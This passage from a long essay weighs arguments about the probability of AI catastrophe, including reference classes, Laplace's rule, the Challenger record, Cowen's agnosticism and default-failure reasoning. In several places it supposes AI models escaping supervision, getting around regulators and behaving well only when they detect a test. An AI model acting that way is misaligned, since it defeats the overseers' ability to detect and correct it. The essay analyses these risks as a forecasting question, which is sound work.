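Narayanan and Kapoor have weaker support for their claim that limiting who can build powerful AI would make the risks worse in the long run. Their 2025 essay gives the reasons that Englander had found missing a year earlier. If everyone relied on a few models, one flaw could affect everyone, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and fewer independent researchers could study the models closely. Both effects are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor would have to weigh them against the danger of more people building powerful AI. They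 write in the same essay that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". If so, there is no reason to be confident that restrictions would increase the risk or that they would reduce it.

### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish AI catastrophe from other dangers by calling it speculative. They mean catastrophe from misalignment, where AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is really zero and further research could settle the question.

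Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and the 2% reflected only the limits of the astronomers' measurements, so further measurements resolved the question. By contrast, an analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is mostly expressing how unpredictable the future is, and more observation probably won't change that. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is more like the asteroid, because predictions of it depend on assumptions about AI that research could confirm or refute.

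The AI Futures Project replied that the distinction fails for nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor don't explain where the analyst's 10% would come from, and forecasters disagree widely about the risk. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one. The base rate is one nuclear conflict in eighty years, but it would stay the same even if Vladimir Putin announced on live television that he was starting a nuclear war. Facts that outsiders don't know, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also be decisive. Anyone who knew the whole future would put the chance of either disaster at 0% or 100%. The group accepts that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but considers this a difference of degree.

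I think the reply refutes the idea that the two probabilities are of different kinds, but some difference remains. Nobody doubts that nuclear war is possible, because countries have the weapons and one has used them. Reasonable people do doubt that an AI could seize power against its makers' wishes, and it is fair to call that speculative.

However, a speculative risk need not be a small one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the worrying assumptions about AI are true, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if they are. The risk is then

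0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

or 6%. Research that settled the assumptions would change it to either 30% or zero, but until then it remains 6%, three times the risk that astronomers gave for YR4. They didn't ignore YR4 while they waited for better measurements.

The AI Futures Project interpreted the distinction as advice to neglect speculative risks, while admitting that Narayanan and Kapoor never say so. This was somewhat unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor recommend research to reduce the uncertainty and want governments to be ready to change course. Another of the group's objections is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will erode social trust, and they consider such harms more important than catastrophe if AI is a normal technology. But nobody has a precise model of social trust either, and AI might conceivably improve it. If a plausible argument justifies worrying about trust,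 it is hard to see why worrying about catastrophe should require more.

### The base-raters of March 2020

The AI Futures Project used COVID-19 to illustrate the danger of dismissing a risk because it depends on unproven assumptions. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. The "growthers" saw how fast it was spreading and expected the growth to continue. The "base-raters" believed that most of the world doesn't change very quickly most of the time, so they doubted that the worst scenarios would happen, even if they couldn't say exactly why. Cowen noted in their favor that, according to Tetlock's research, this way of thinking is often more reliable than expert opinion. He was becoming more concerned but didn't know which side was right, and it turned out to be the growthers.

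The people who judged the outbreak by base rates used roughly everything that usually happens as their reference class. A better and much more alarming class would have been outbreaks of a contagious virus that had already escaped containment. Someone who expects AI to be manageable because most technologies have been is reasoning in a similar way. This reasoning is sensible and gives the right answer in most years, but it can't identify the exceptions in advance.

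A single example chosen with hindsight doesn't show how often people who rely on base rates are wrong. The AI Futures Project raises this objection itself, citing the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as a false alarm. It answers that people shouldn't act as if great uncertainty were proof of safety, which doesn't require them to believe every alarm.

That is reasonable, but the growthers could rely on epidemiologists' well-tested theory of how infections multiply and on new case counts every day. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no equivalent. The group's own forecast, that AI will start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, comes from models of AI research that lack a comparable record. COVID-19 is therefore a good reason to distrust the argument that big changes are rare, but it does little to support any particular forecast about AI.

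### Narayanan's condition

In November 2025 both groups explained their disagreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to bring gradual economic growth, as earlier innovations had. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research, through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

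Two months earlier, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had restated their view as the causal claim that AI affects society when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so there are many opportunities to shape what it does. They called this a very weak claim and thought it would remain true even if AI began improving itself, because many of the limits on AI's power are external to the technology.

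Narayanan (2026) attached a condition to the claim in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul. The talk argued that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

This concedes a good deal. The AI Futures Project never denied that factories were slow to adopt electricity. It argued that AI would at some point stop resembling electricity, and the condition leaves that possibility open. To get from Narayanan's framework to a prediction of safety, someone has to add an estimate of how likely the discontinuity is and what would follow it. Write D for the discontinuity and, as before, C for catastrophe:

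P(C) = P(D) × P(C if D) + P(not D) × P(C if not D)

Suppose the framework is so reassuring that the risk without a discontinuity is only 0.1%. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that a discontinuity has a 20% chance of happening and would bring a 10% risk of catastrophe. The total is

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0208

or about 2%, and nearly all of it comes from the case that the condition excludes. The history of slow adoption helps to justify the 0.1%, but not the other two figures.

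Narayanan separately argues that even if a company achieved recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformed economy wouldn't follow automatically, because the obstacles are outside the laboratory. Testing a new drug can take thousands of patients and ten to fifteen years, however clever its designer. Nobody will ever predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny disturbances grow too quickly. Narayanan thinks people are already close to similar limits in a surprising number of tasks.

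These are good reasons to doubt that a laboratory breakthrough would put everyone out of work overnight, which was the main worry Narayanan was addressing. They are weaker reasons to doubt that people could lose control of AI, because an obstacle that delays the benefits of AI doesn't necessarily delay the harms. Drug trials, for example, take years because people insist on evidence that a drug is safe and effective, but an AI that was causing harm wouldn't need to wait for such evidence. Narayanan himself said that a gradual future under human direction was "not guaranteed".

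In a note posted in September 2026, Narayanan cited a more recent precedent than electricity. Many companies now have AI write nearly all of their code, but they still need software engineers and release software only moderately faster than before. He thinks we should expect much the same as AI takes over more of AI research, though he adds that the precedent is no guarantee. Software engineering is a closer match for AI research than factory electrification is, but it is only one case and about a year old.

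In the note, Narayanan also expects people to remain necessary for work that is too hard to specify as a task, and he welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps them in charge. "Full" recursive self-improvement would remove them from the process, and he considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He therefore does not predict that AI will be safe whatever companies do.

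*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It described the estimate as very uncertain, and Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from publication. People were still directing the work, so this isn't the closed loop that worries Narayanan. But AI is already speeding up its own development, and past technologies such as the dynamo offer little help in judging how far this will go, because they didn't help design their successors.

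### Newport's denial

Other critics of doom forecasts attach no such condition. Several Anthropic employees had said online that the kind of AI they were building might kill billions of people within a few years. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and popular author, responded in September in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. He argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether one is possible, that any route to it would need many more major innovations, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s to avoid discussing technical details.

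None of this relies on earlier technologies, so the lack of a reference class doesn't count directly against it. But Newport's confidence doesn't follow from his premise that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine. If that's true, nobody knows how many innovations are missing or how soon someone will find them. To be sure that these companies can't build such a machine, he would need a theory of what their methods can never achieve, and he doesn't offer one in the post.

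The age of the idea doesn't support Newport's argument either. When the mathematician I. J. Good described machines designing better machines in 1965, the idea was pure speculation. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. Narayanan is no more persuaded by forecasts of doom than Newport is, but he takes the companies' plans seriously and thinks some form of recursive self-improvement is achievable.

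Newport expects reckless AI experiments to cause more cyberattacks and wants someone to intervene against the companies responsible. But his confidence that these experiments won't cause a far worse disaster depends on a single technical judgment. If a company did build a superintelligent machine, he would have no other reason to be confident. Narayanan could still hope that regulators, courts and hospitals would limit what the machine could do. They have a long record of slowing down new technologies, but none of those technologies was trying to get around them.

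## Calculating how much confidence past cases could support

If skeptics accepted a reference class, forecasters could use simple formulas to turn its record of past cases into a probability. The same formulas show how long a record must be to justify much confidence.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander described two classes that might include AI. The first is major inventions. People have made about a hundred since the beginning of agriculture, and none killed humanity, so the base rate is 0%. The second is more intelligent species that arose from earlier ones, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*. This has happened about a dozen times, and the new species wiped out its predecessor each time, so the base rate is 100%. Alexander believed neither figure and put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He argued that anyone who cites a base rate has to justify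 their choice of class.

### From a record to a probability

An outcome that has never happened in a hundred cases may still happen in the next one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule that allows for this. If an outcome has happened s times in n cases, the chance of it in the next case is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

This amounts to adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with the outcome and one without. For the inventions and the species, the rule gives

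(0 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 0.01

(12 + 1)/(12 + 2) ≈ 0.93

or about 1% and 93%.

A second method is to calculate how high the risk could be before the record became surprising. If every major invention had a 3% chance of killing humanity, the chance of a hundred harmless ones in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3% the 95% upper bound. For n harmless cases, the bound is roughly 3/n when n is above about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths. For the species, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of about 78%.

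Drug companies use the bound for side effects that never appeared in their trials. It is not a best guess of how common a side effect is, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make one look more common than it is.

Both methods treat the cases as tosses of a single coin, independent and with the same probability each time, and AI as the next toss. This describes inventions poorly, since the printing press was never as dangerous as the atomic bomb. Laplace's rule also assumes that every base rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible before anyone looked at the record, so it starts from a 50% chance that an invention will kill everyone.

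When an outcome has never happened, the estimate of its risk depends heavily on the starting assumption. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction. Laplace's rule puts the next patient's risk at 0.6%, and the upper bound is 1.8%. But radiologists already knew that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. Winkler and colleagues started from that figure, made some allowance for the new agent being worse, and estimated a risk of only 0.022%.

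Laplace's rule is arguably too pessimistic about inventions, because nobody ever had reason to think that the plow was as likely as not to end humanity. But the low figure for the contrast agent came mainly from knowledge of the old agent, and superintelligent AI has no comparable predecessor. Laplace recognized that counting past cases leaves out other knowledge. He calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, then added that the odds were far better for anyone who understood why it rises.

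A record without extinctions has a further weakness, because nobody would survive an extinction to record it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how this affected the safety case for particle colliders. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the Earth. But observers on a surviving planet would see the same thing even if such collisions had destroyed most other planets. The history of inventions still provides some evidence, because survivors would have noticed if several inventions had each killed half of humanity.

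### How long the record would have to be

We can also start from the risk someone claims and work out how many harmless cases would support it. For a risk below 0.1%, Laplace's rule requires 1/(n + 2) to be less than 0.001, so n must be about 1,000. The upper bound requires 3/n to be less than 0.001, so n must be about 3,000.

| Risk claimed | Harmless cases needed by Laplace's rule | Harmless cases needed by the 95% bound |
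|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 300 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.015% | about 6,700 | 20,000 |
| One in a million | about 1 million | 3 million |

The third row, a thousandth of Lina Khan's 15%, is roughly where Narayanan and Kapoor would start to call someone a techno-optimist, judging by their remark in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. That is a threshold for a label and not their estimate of the risk, so the table doesn't show that they made a mistake. But it does show that the history of inventions alone couldn't justify an estimate that low. At Alexander's rate of a hundred major inventions in about 12,000 years, people would need some 800,000 years to make the 6,700 required.

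The risk society should tolerate may be lower still. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, notes that commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. No count of past inventions could show that AI meets that standard, so the evidence would have to come from understanding how AI works.

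The same arithmetic applies to predictions of doom. Alexander counted a dozen species in his second class. To support a 99% chance of doom, Laplace's rule would require about 98 species, all of which had wiped out their predecessors, and the 95% bound would require about 300.

A forecaster may also be unsure which class is the right one. Suppose an optimist is 99% sure that AI belongs with the inventions and gives only a 1% chance to its belonging with the successor species. The risk is then

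0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.93 ≈ 0.019

or about 2%, twice the figure for inventions alone. If the record of inventions were long enough to bring its own risk down to zero, the remaining doubt would still leave a risk of 0.9%. An optimist who claims less than 0.1% therefore has to be about 99.9% sure that the second class is irrelevant, and counting more inventions doesn't help with that.

### Freitas-Groff's six classes

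Alexander's counts were rough because he only needed an illustration. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected data on six reference classes. For most of them, he estimated the chance of human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, or both. The table gives his ranges for the first fifty years of superhuman AI.

| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources |
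|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 to 67% | almost 0 to 50% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 to 0.06% | not estimated |
| Governments and corporations | not estimated | 5% to 50% |
| Earlier inventions | 0.6% to 6% | 1% to 18% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 34% to 69% |
| Defective products | almost 0 to 59% | not estimated |

Some of these figures are stand-ins. For products, the first column is the chance of a serious defect, such as one that leads to a car recall. For inventions, the second column is the chance that a major one transforms the world.

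Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways to get the overall ranges mentioned earlier, one in 10,000 to one in six for extinction by 2070 and 5% to 60% for resources. The averages ran from 0.03% to 4% for extinction and from 16% to 26% for resources. The resource figures are expected shares, not probabilities of disaster, since people might be content to let AI run a large part of the economy. He thought the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes people permanently losing power, should lie between the two ranges.

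Much of the spread comes from decisions about what to count. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimates for that class depend only on how many past inventions could reasonably have frightened people at the time. His formula implies about 80 such inventions for the low estimate of 0.6% and about seven for the high estimate of 6%. Alexander's count of a hundred inventions is disputable in the same way, because most of them never threatened anyone. If only seven did, Laplace's rule gives 11% instead of 1%.

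The species class is even more sensitive to which species are counted. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out soon after humans arrived, but the other great apes seem to have caused no extinctions. The rate falls from 50% to about 6% when averaged over all eight living great ape species, and to 0.1% when averaged over some 450 primate species. Freitas-Groff found it exceptionally rare for a new species to drive an old one extinct, apart from cases where one species evolves into another. That weakens Alexander's twelve out of twelve, since a species that gradually evolved into its successor was not killed off by it.

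Freitas-Groff's estimates range from one in 10,000 to one in six. He called the exercise rough and full of subjective judgments, but argued that even a range this wide is useful, because it at least shows which classes someone has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. High estimates depend on what humans did to other animals, while low ones depend on known threats such as asteroids, for which forecasters have more evidence than a count of harmless cases. The techno-optimist's 0.015% is near the bottom of his range. But he expected the class of known threats to understate the danger from AI, because an AI pursuing a goal is more likely than an accident to kill everyone.

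### The record of past AI models

Optimists also have a record made up entirely of AI systems. Companies have released many models, people have warned about many of them, and none has caused a catastrophe. If fifty releases were independent trials with the same chance of catastrophe, Laplace's rule would put the risk of the next one at about 2%, with an upper bound of 6%. A 2% risk would be alarming for a single release, but each harmless release would lower the estimate.

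But each model is more capable than the last. In *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagined a doctor warning people about an untested drug. They take 100 milligrams and are fine, then 250, then 500. Each time the doctor warns them not to go higher, and they conclude that the doctor is a fraud. Then they take 1,000 milligrams and die. The earlier doses were good evidence about doses of that size but weak evidence about larger ones.

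Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that one of the next ten generations of AI will be the first dangerous one, with each equally likely, and a 50% chance that none will be. Each generation then has a 5% chance. After five harmless generations, the overall chance of danger has fallen to

0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33

but the chance that the very next generation is dangerous has risen to

0.05/(0.25 + 0.5) ≈ 0.07

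After a harmless release, the forecaster should be less worried about AI in general but slightly more worried about the next release. Under Laplace's rule, every harmless release instead makes the next one look safer. Which approach is right depends on whether the danger is about the same for every model or begins at some level of ability.

Pessimists cannot use this argument indefinitely. One reader of Astral Codex Ten asked how many harmless doses it should take before the doctor admits to being wrong. Another answered with the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen in the next 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. One day without the event should barely lower that confidence, but 990 such days should lower it to about 50%. The method works only if the forecaster says in advance when the event is due. A pessimist who doesn't say how capable a model has to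 be before it becomes dangerous can always avoid admitting error.

A third reader thought that past releases provide protection as well as evidence, because defenders who have practiced with many slightly weaker models could probably stop a stronger one. This is a good reason for some optimism, though, as another reader replied, it depends on the weaker models being trustworthy and their owners cooperating.

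People relied too much on a clean record with the space shuttle. *Challenger* exploded in 1986, on the program's twenty-fifth flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), reported that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight at one in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about one in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Twenty-four safe flights could not support so low an estimate, since Laplace's rule puts the risk after such a record at 1/26, or about 4%.

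NASA had a better reference class. A safety officer had examined almost 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that one in 25 had failed. Feynman thought that careful work might bring the rate a little below one in 100. NASA officials objected that the figures didn't apply to the shuttle because those rockets carried no crew. Yet they also cited the historical success of crewed flights. They used history only when it was reassuring, and a critic might suspect AI optimists of doing the same.

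The shuttle's record was also worse than it looked. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case through a third of the seal's radius. Because the seals had held, officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening. He compared the officials' reasoning to taking comfort in surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Minor AI failures can mislead people in the same way. No catastrophe followed when Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but the company had still released an update without testing it.

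The comparison is limited because, as Price points out while also applying the *Challenger* case to AI, the engineers who gave the warning worked for the company that made the seals, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that people fear. The general lesson is that a safe record applies to a new model only if whatever kept the earlier models safe is still there. Their record is good evidence if they were harmless because companies supervised them well and that supervision also works on the new model. But if they were harmless because they couldn't escape supervision, the record stops applying once a model can. Someone who knows only that nothing went wrong can't tell which explanation is true.

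### Allowing for a flawed argument

An optimist might put the record aside and offer an argument that catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Such an argument can be wrong, just as a forecaster's model can, and Ord and colleagues allow for this with a formula. Write A for the argument being sound and, as before, C for catastrophe:

P(C) = P(C if A) × P(A) + P(C if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it is unsound and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is. The total is

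0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05%. That is 500 times what the argument claimed.

A 1% chance of a serious mistake is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Arguments about AI have no tested theory behind them and rely heavily on judgment, so they probably fail more often than arguments in physics. If the chance of a flaw were 20%, the risk in the example would be 1%.

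A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. One American particle collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed that its safety case had ignored the fact that people can only observe a past they survived. When they corrected the mistake, the estimated risk fell. So the formula also needs the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and reference class skeptics say nobody knows that number for AI. To defend a total risk of one in a million when the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, an optimist would have to show that the risk if it is flawed is below one in 10,000.

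The best way to reduce the problem is to have several independent arguments. Physicists gave three reasons why the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't destroy the Earth with a black hole. Any black holes it made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. And if both claims were wrong, any black hole that could quickly consume the Earth would also have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that all three are unsound is one in 1,000.

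Optimists about AI also point to several protections, including slow adoption, commercial pressure for reliable products, and technical controls. But these are not fully independent, because an AI far more capable than people might get around all of them at once.

The formula may seem to prove too much, since nobody can be absolutely certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. In contrast, people have at least described how AI might cause a disaster, though they disagree about whether the descriptions are realistic.

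The formula applies to arguments for doom as well. Take an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with the same 1% chance of being unsound and the same 5% risk if it is:

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.98

The estimate falls by only one percentage point because 99% is a much less extreme claim than one in a million, not because the calculation favors pessimists. An argument that put the chance of survival at one in a million would be weakened as much as the optimist's was, since the same 1% chance of a flaw would raise the chance of survival to almost 1%.

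A 1% chance of a flaw is also too generous for most arguments that doom is nearly certain, since they need many things to be true at once. If an argument has ten independent steps, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The probability of doom is then

0.99 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.18 ≈ 0.82

If each step has a 10% chance of error, the argument has only a 35% chance of being sound, and the probability of doom falls to about 38%.

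## Describing ignorance without favoring either side

If a skeptic rejects every reference class, optimists cannot cite a record and must say what follows from knowing nothing. Cowen (2023), the economist who wrote about growthers and base-raters in 2020, did this in a March 2023 essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution.

### Cowen's agnosticism

Cowen compared AI to the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea what was coming, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the long-term or even medium-term effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as possible but pretty unlikely.

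He also argues that people who think about AI for a long time become pessimistic because destroying things is easier than creating them, and a story in which everything blows up is easier to tell than one about how a society holds together. So someone who imagines the future from a blank slate will drift toward predicting doom whether or not it is likely. This is a good reason to distrust the pessimists' confidence, but it isn't evidence that things will go well.

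In the same essay, Cowen expects AI to do considerably more good than harm. But if nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, he can't predict that balance either.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. No past case resembles this, and nobody could say what the aliens want, but few people would conclude that the ship was harmless. People do know more about AI than about the starship, since they are building AI themselves. That knowledge may be reassuring, but anyone who relies on it is no longer agnostic.

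Cowen could answer that he never called AI certainly safe, and only put extinction on a par with other distant futures. But catastrophe can be much more likely than any single future that ends in it. If thirty of a hundred equally likely futures end in catastrophe, each of the thirty has a 1% chance, but together they make the chance of catastrophe 30%. Cowen doesn't say what share of the futures he has in mind would end badly. Alexander complained that "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%, the second being his own estimate, and that the phrase lets a writer avoid dismissing the danger while still telling readers not to worry.

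### The empiricist defense

The best defense of Cowen comes from empiricism. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that people learn what causes what only from experience, never by reasoning alone. Nobody has any experience of a superintelligent machine, so an argument about what one would do is a chain of untested inferences. Thinking about it longer may make it more convincing but not more reliable. In his essay "Of Commerce", Hume warned against plans that depend on a long chain of consequences, because something is sure to upset them. Cowen makes much the same complaint about nine-part arguments built from concepts first discussed years ago on LessWrong, an online forum where many of the arguments for doom originated.

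On this reading, Cowen refuses to let an untested argument change his mind, but he doesn't infer safety from uncertainty. Refusing is often wise, even when he can't find the mistake in the argument.

If AI has no reference class, someone who sets aside the argument for AI doom has no base rate to go back to and needs some other reason to think extinction unlikely.

Hume's warning also applies to reassuring arguments. The claim that companies will keep control of superintelligent machines because customers want reliable products is an inference about machines that nobody has observed. Some empiricists add that an AI would have to learn from slow experiments, so it couldn't outwit everyone just by thinking. They may be right, but this is also a prediction about an untested machine. A consistent empiricist would ask forecasters who put the chance of AI doom at 90% or at 0.01% to give less extreme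 estimates.

### Dividing up the outcomes

The classical rule for ignorance is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that no evidence distinguishes. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921 and warned that it could lead to contradictions. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science John D. Norton retells Keynes's example of a book that nobody has seen. We have no more reason to expect its cover to be red than not, so the principle gives red a probability of ½. The same reasoning gives ½ to black and ½ to blue, but then the three probabilities add up to 1½, which is impossible.

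Applied to AI, the principle gives whatever answer the list of outcomes was going to produce.

| Outcomes listed | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 50% |
| Catastrophe; an ordinary technology; an upheaval that people survive and control | 33% |
| Catastrophe; 99 different ways of avoiding it | 1% |
| 99 different kinds of catastrophe; no catastrophe | 99% |

Alexander made fun of the third row by listing what the aliens in the starship might want. They might be scientists or missionaries, or they might need uranium for the journey home. Someone who invented enough motives could push the chance of death below 0.5%. But one of the motives he lists is a religion that obliges the aliens to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years, which plainly shouldn't count for as much as the possibility that they are scientists.

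Alexander's own advice has the same weakness. He says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50% (the first row of the table), and that any other figure needs an argument. But if greeblic is one of three colors that a bloxor might be, 50% fails just as it did for the book, so it needs an argument too. Alexander didn't use this rule to get his 33% for AI, which he presents as a judgment reached after much thought.

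Dividing the outcomes as finely as possible before sharing out the probability is an obvious repair, but it can still depend on knowledge rather than ignorance. For two tossed coins, it means counting heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads separately, which gives the right answer of ¼ for two heads. Norton points out that this answer is right because of how people toss coins. If the two coins are in a collector's display, the collector has probably put one each way up to show both sides, so the four outcomes are not equally likely.

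Many quantities also have no finest division, and different ways of measuring them give different answers. Suppose that AI will surpass people at everything in 10 to 100 years, and that people need 20 years to learn how to control it. If every year is equally likely, the chance that AI arrives too soon is

(20 − 10)/(100 − 10) ≈ 0.11

or 11%. Someone else might think about the speed of progress. AI that takes 100 years covers 1% of the remaining distance each year, AI that takes 20 years covers 5%, and AI that takes 10 years covers 10%. If every speed from 1% to 10% is equally likely, the chance that AI arrives too soon is

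(10 − 5)/(10 − 1) ≈ 0.56

or 56%. Both forecasters know exactly the same things and treat every possibility alike, but one is five times as worried as the other.

Norton concludes that no probability can represent complete ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it the same support as its denial, and splitting an outcome into parts shouldn't change its support. It follows that every outcome gets the same support unless logic alone settles whether it happens. Catastrophe, no catastrophe, and AI turning out to be an ordinary technology all get equal support, even though the last is only one way to avoid catastrophe. Probabilities can't behave like this, because the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of its parts.

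This is about as even-handed as a description of ignorance can be, but hardly anyone is in the state it describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) questions whether people ever lack evidence completely, outside artificial examples. Even before tossing a coin, they know something about physics and other coins. People also know a fair amount about AI, including that companies want it to be useful and that it sometimes does things its makers didn't intend.

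### Default success and default failure

Cowen treats doom as one special story among many, but some pessimists think survival is the special case. They argue that very few of the ways to arrange matter include living people, and that the Earth suits people so well only because people keep it that way. In their view, if something more capable took charge and wanted something else, most of what it might do would leave no room for people.

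But this is the fourth row of the table again, and Cowen's version is the third. Companies don't pick an AI at random from all possible machines, so we can infer little about which they will build from the number of deadly ones. To find out whether safety or doom is the default, someone has to look at how failures happen.

In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, AI safety researcher Langosco (2023) proposes a distinction that describes ignorance without favoring either side. In a default-success situation, accidents are rare because several things have to go wrong at once. A modern airliner, for example, may crash only if bad weather coincides with a radio failure and a pilot's mistake. In a default-failure situation, accidents are normal because any one of many faults is enough. A new computer program usually fails the first time, and fixing one bug exposes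 the next. Langosco finds default failure in first attempts, such as rocket tests, and in systems under attack by a competent adversary, as in computer security.

The difference can matter more than how good the parts are. Take parts that each work 95% of the time, independently of one another. If an accident happens only when three of them fail together, its probability is

0.05³ ≈ 0.0001

or about 0.01%. If an accident happens unless twenty of them all work, its probability is

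1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%.

The distinction also changes what uncertainty does to a forecast. The ten-step argument for doom, with its 82% chance of being sound, gave a total risk of 82% on the assumption that the risk is only 5% if the argument is flawed. That assumption suits a default-success case. If AI is a default-failure case, with a 60% risk even when the argument is flawed, the total is

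0.99 × 0.82 + 0.60 × 0.18 ≈ 0.92

so doubting the argument reduces the risk much less. Langosco compares this to telling a company's head of security, who thinks the system is insecure, that nobody fully understands the system. The head of security may well be wrong about the details, but not understanding a system rarely makes it harder to break into. Langosco does accept that a forecaster at 99% should come down somewhat, perhaps to 90%, because of possible good surprises such as stricter regulation or better methods for seeing how AI works.

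This helps pessimists only if AI is a default-failure case, and Langosco leaves the argument for that to others. The computer program example is less gloomy than it looks, because programmers can keep trying until the program works, which turns a default-failure situation into a default-success one. Early aircraft were very dangerous, and airliners became safe partly because engineers could study the wreckage. A default-failure situation leads to catastrophe only if an early failure is bad enough to prevent another attempt.

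The most useful evidence would show how AI systems fail and whether people can recover. AI would look like aviation if control methods that worked on one model also worked unchanged on more capable ones, and if serious incidents happened only when several unrelated safeguards failed together. It would look like computer security if each new model failed in ways nobody had predicted, if a single trick defeated several safeguards, or if models behaved well only when they detected a test. The last would be the most worrying, because a model that hides its behavior is an adversary, and people may not learn much from its early failures.

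### Ranges in place of single numbers

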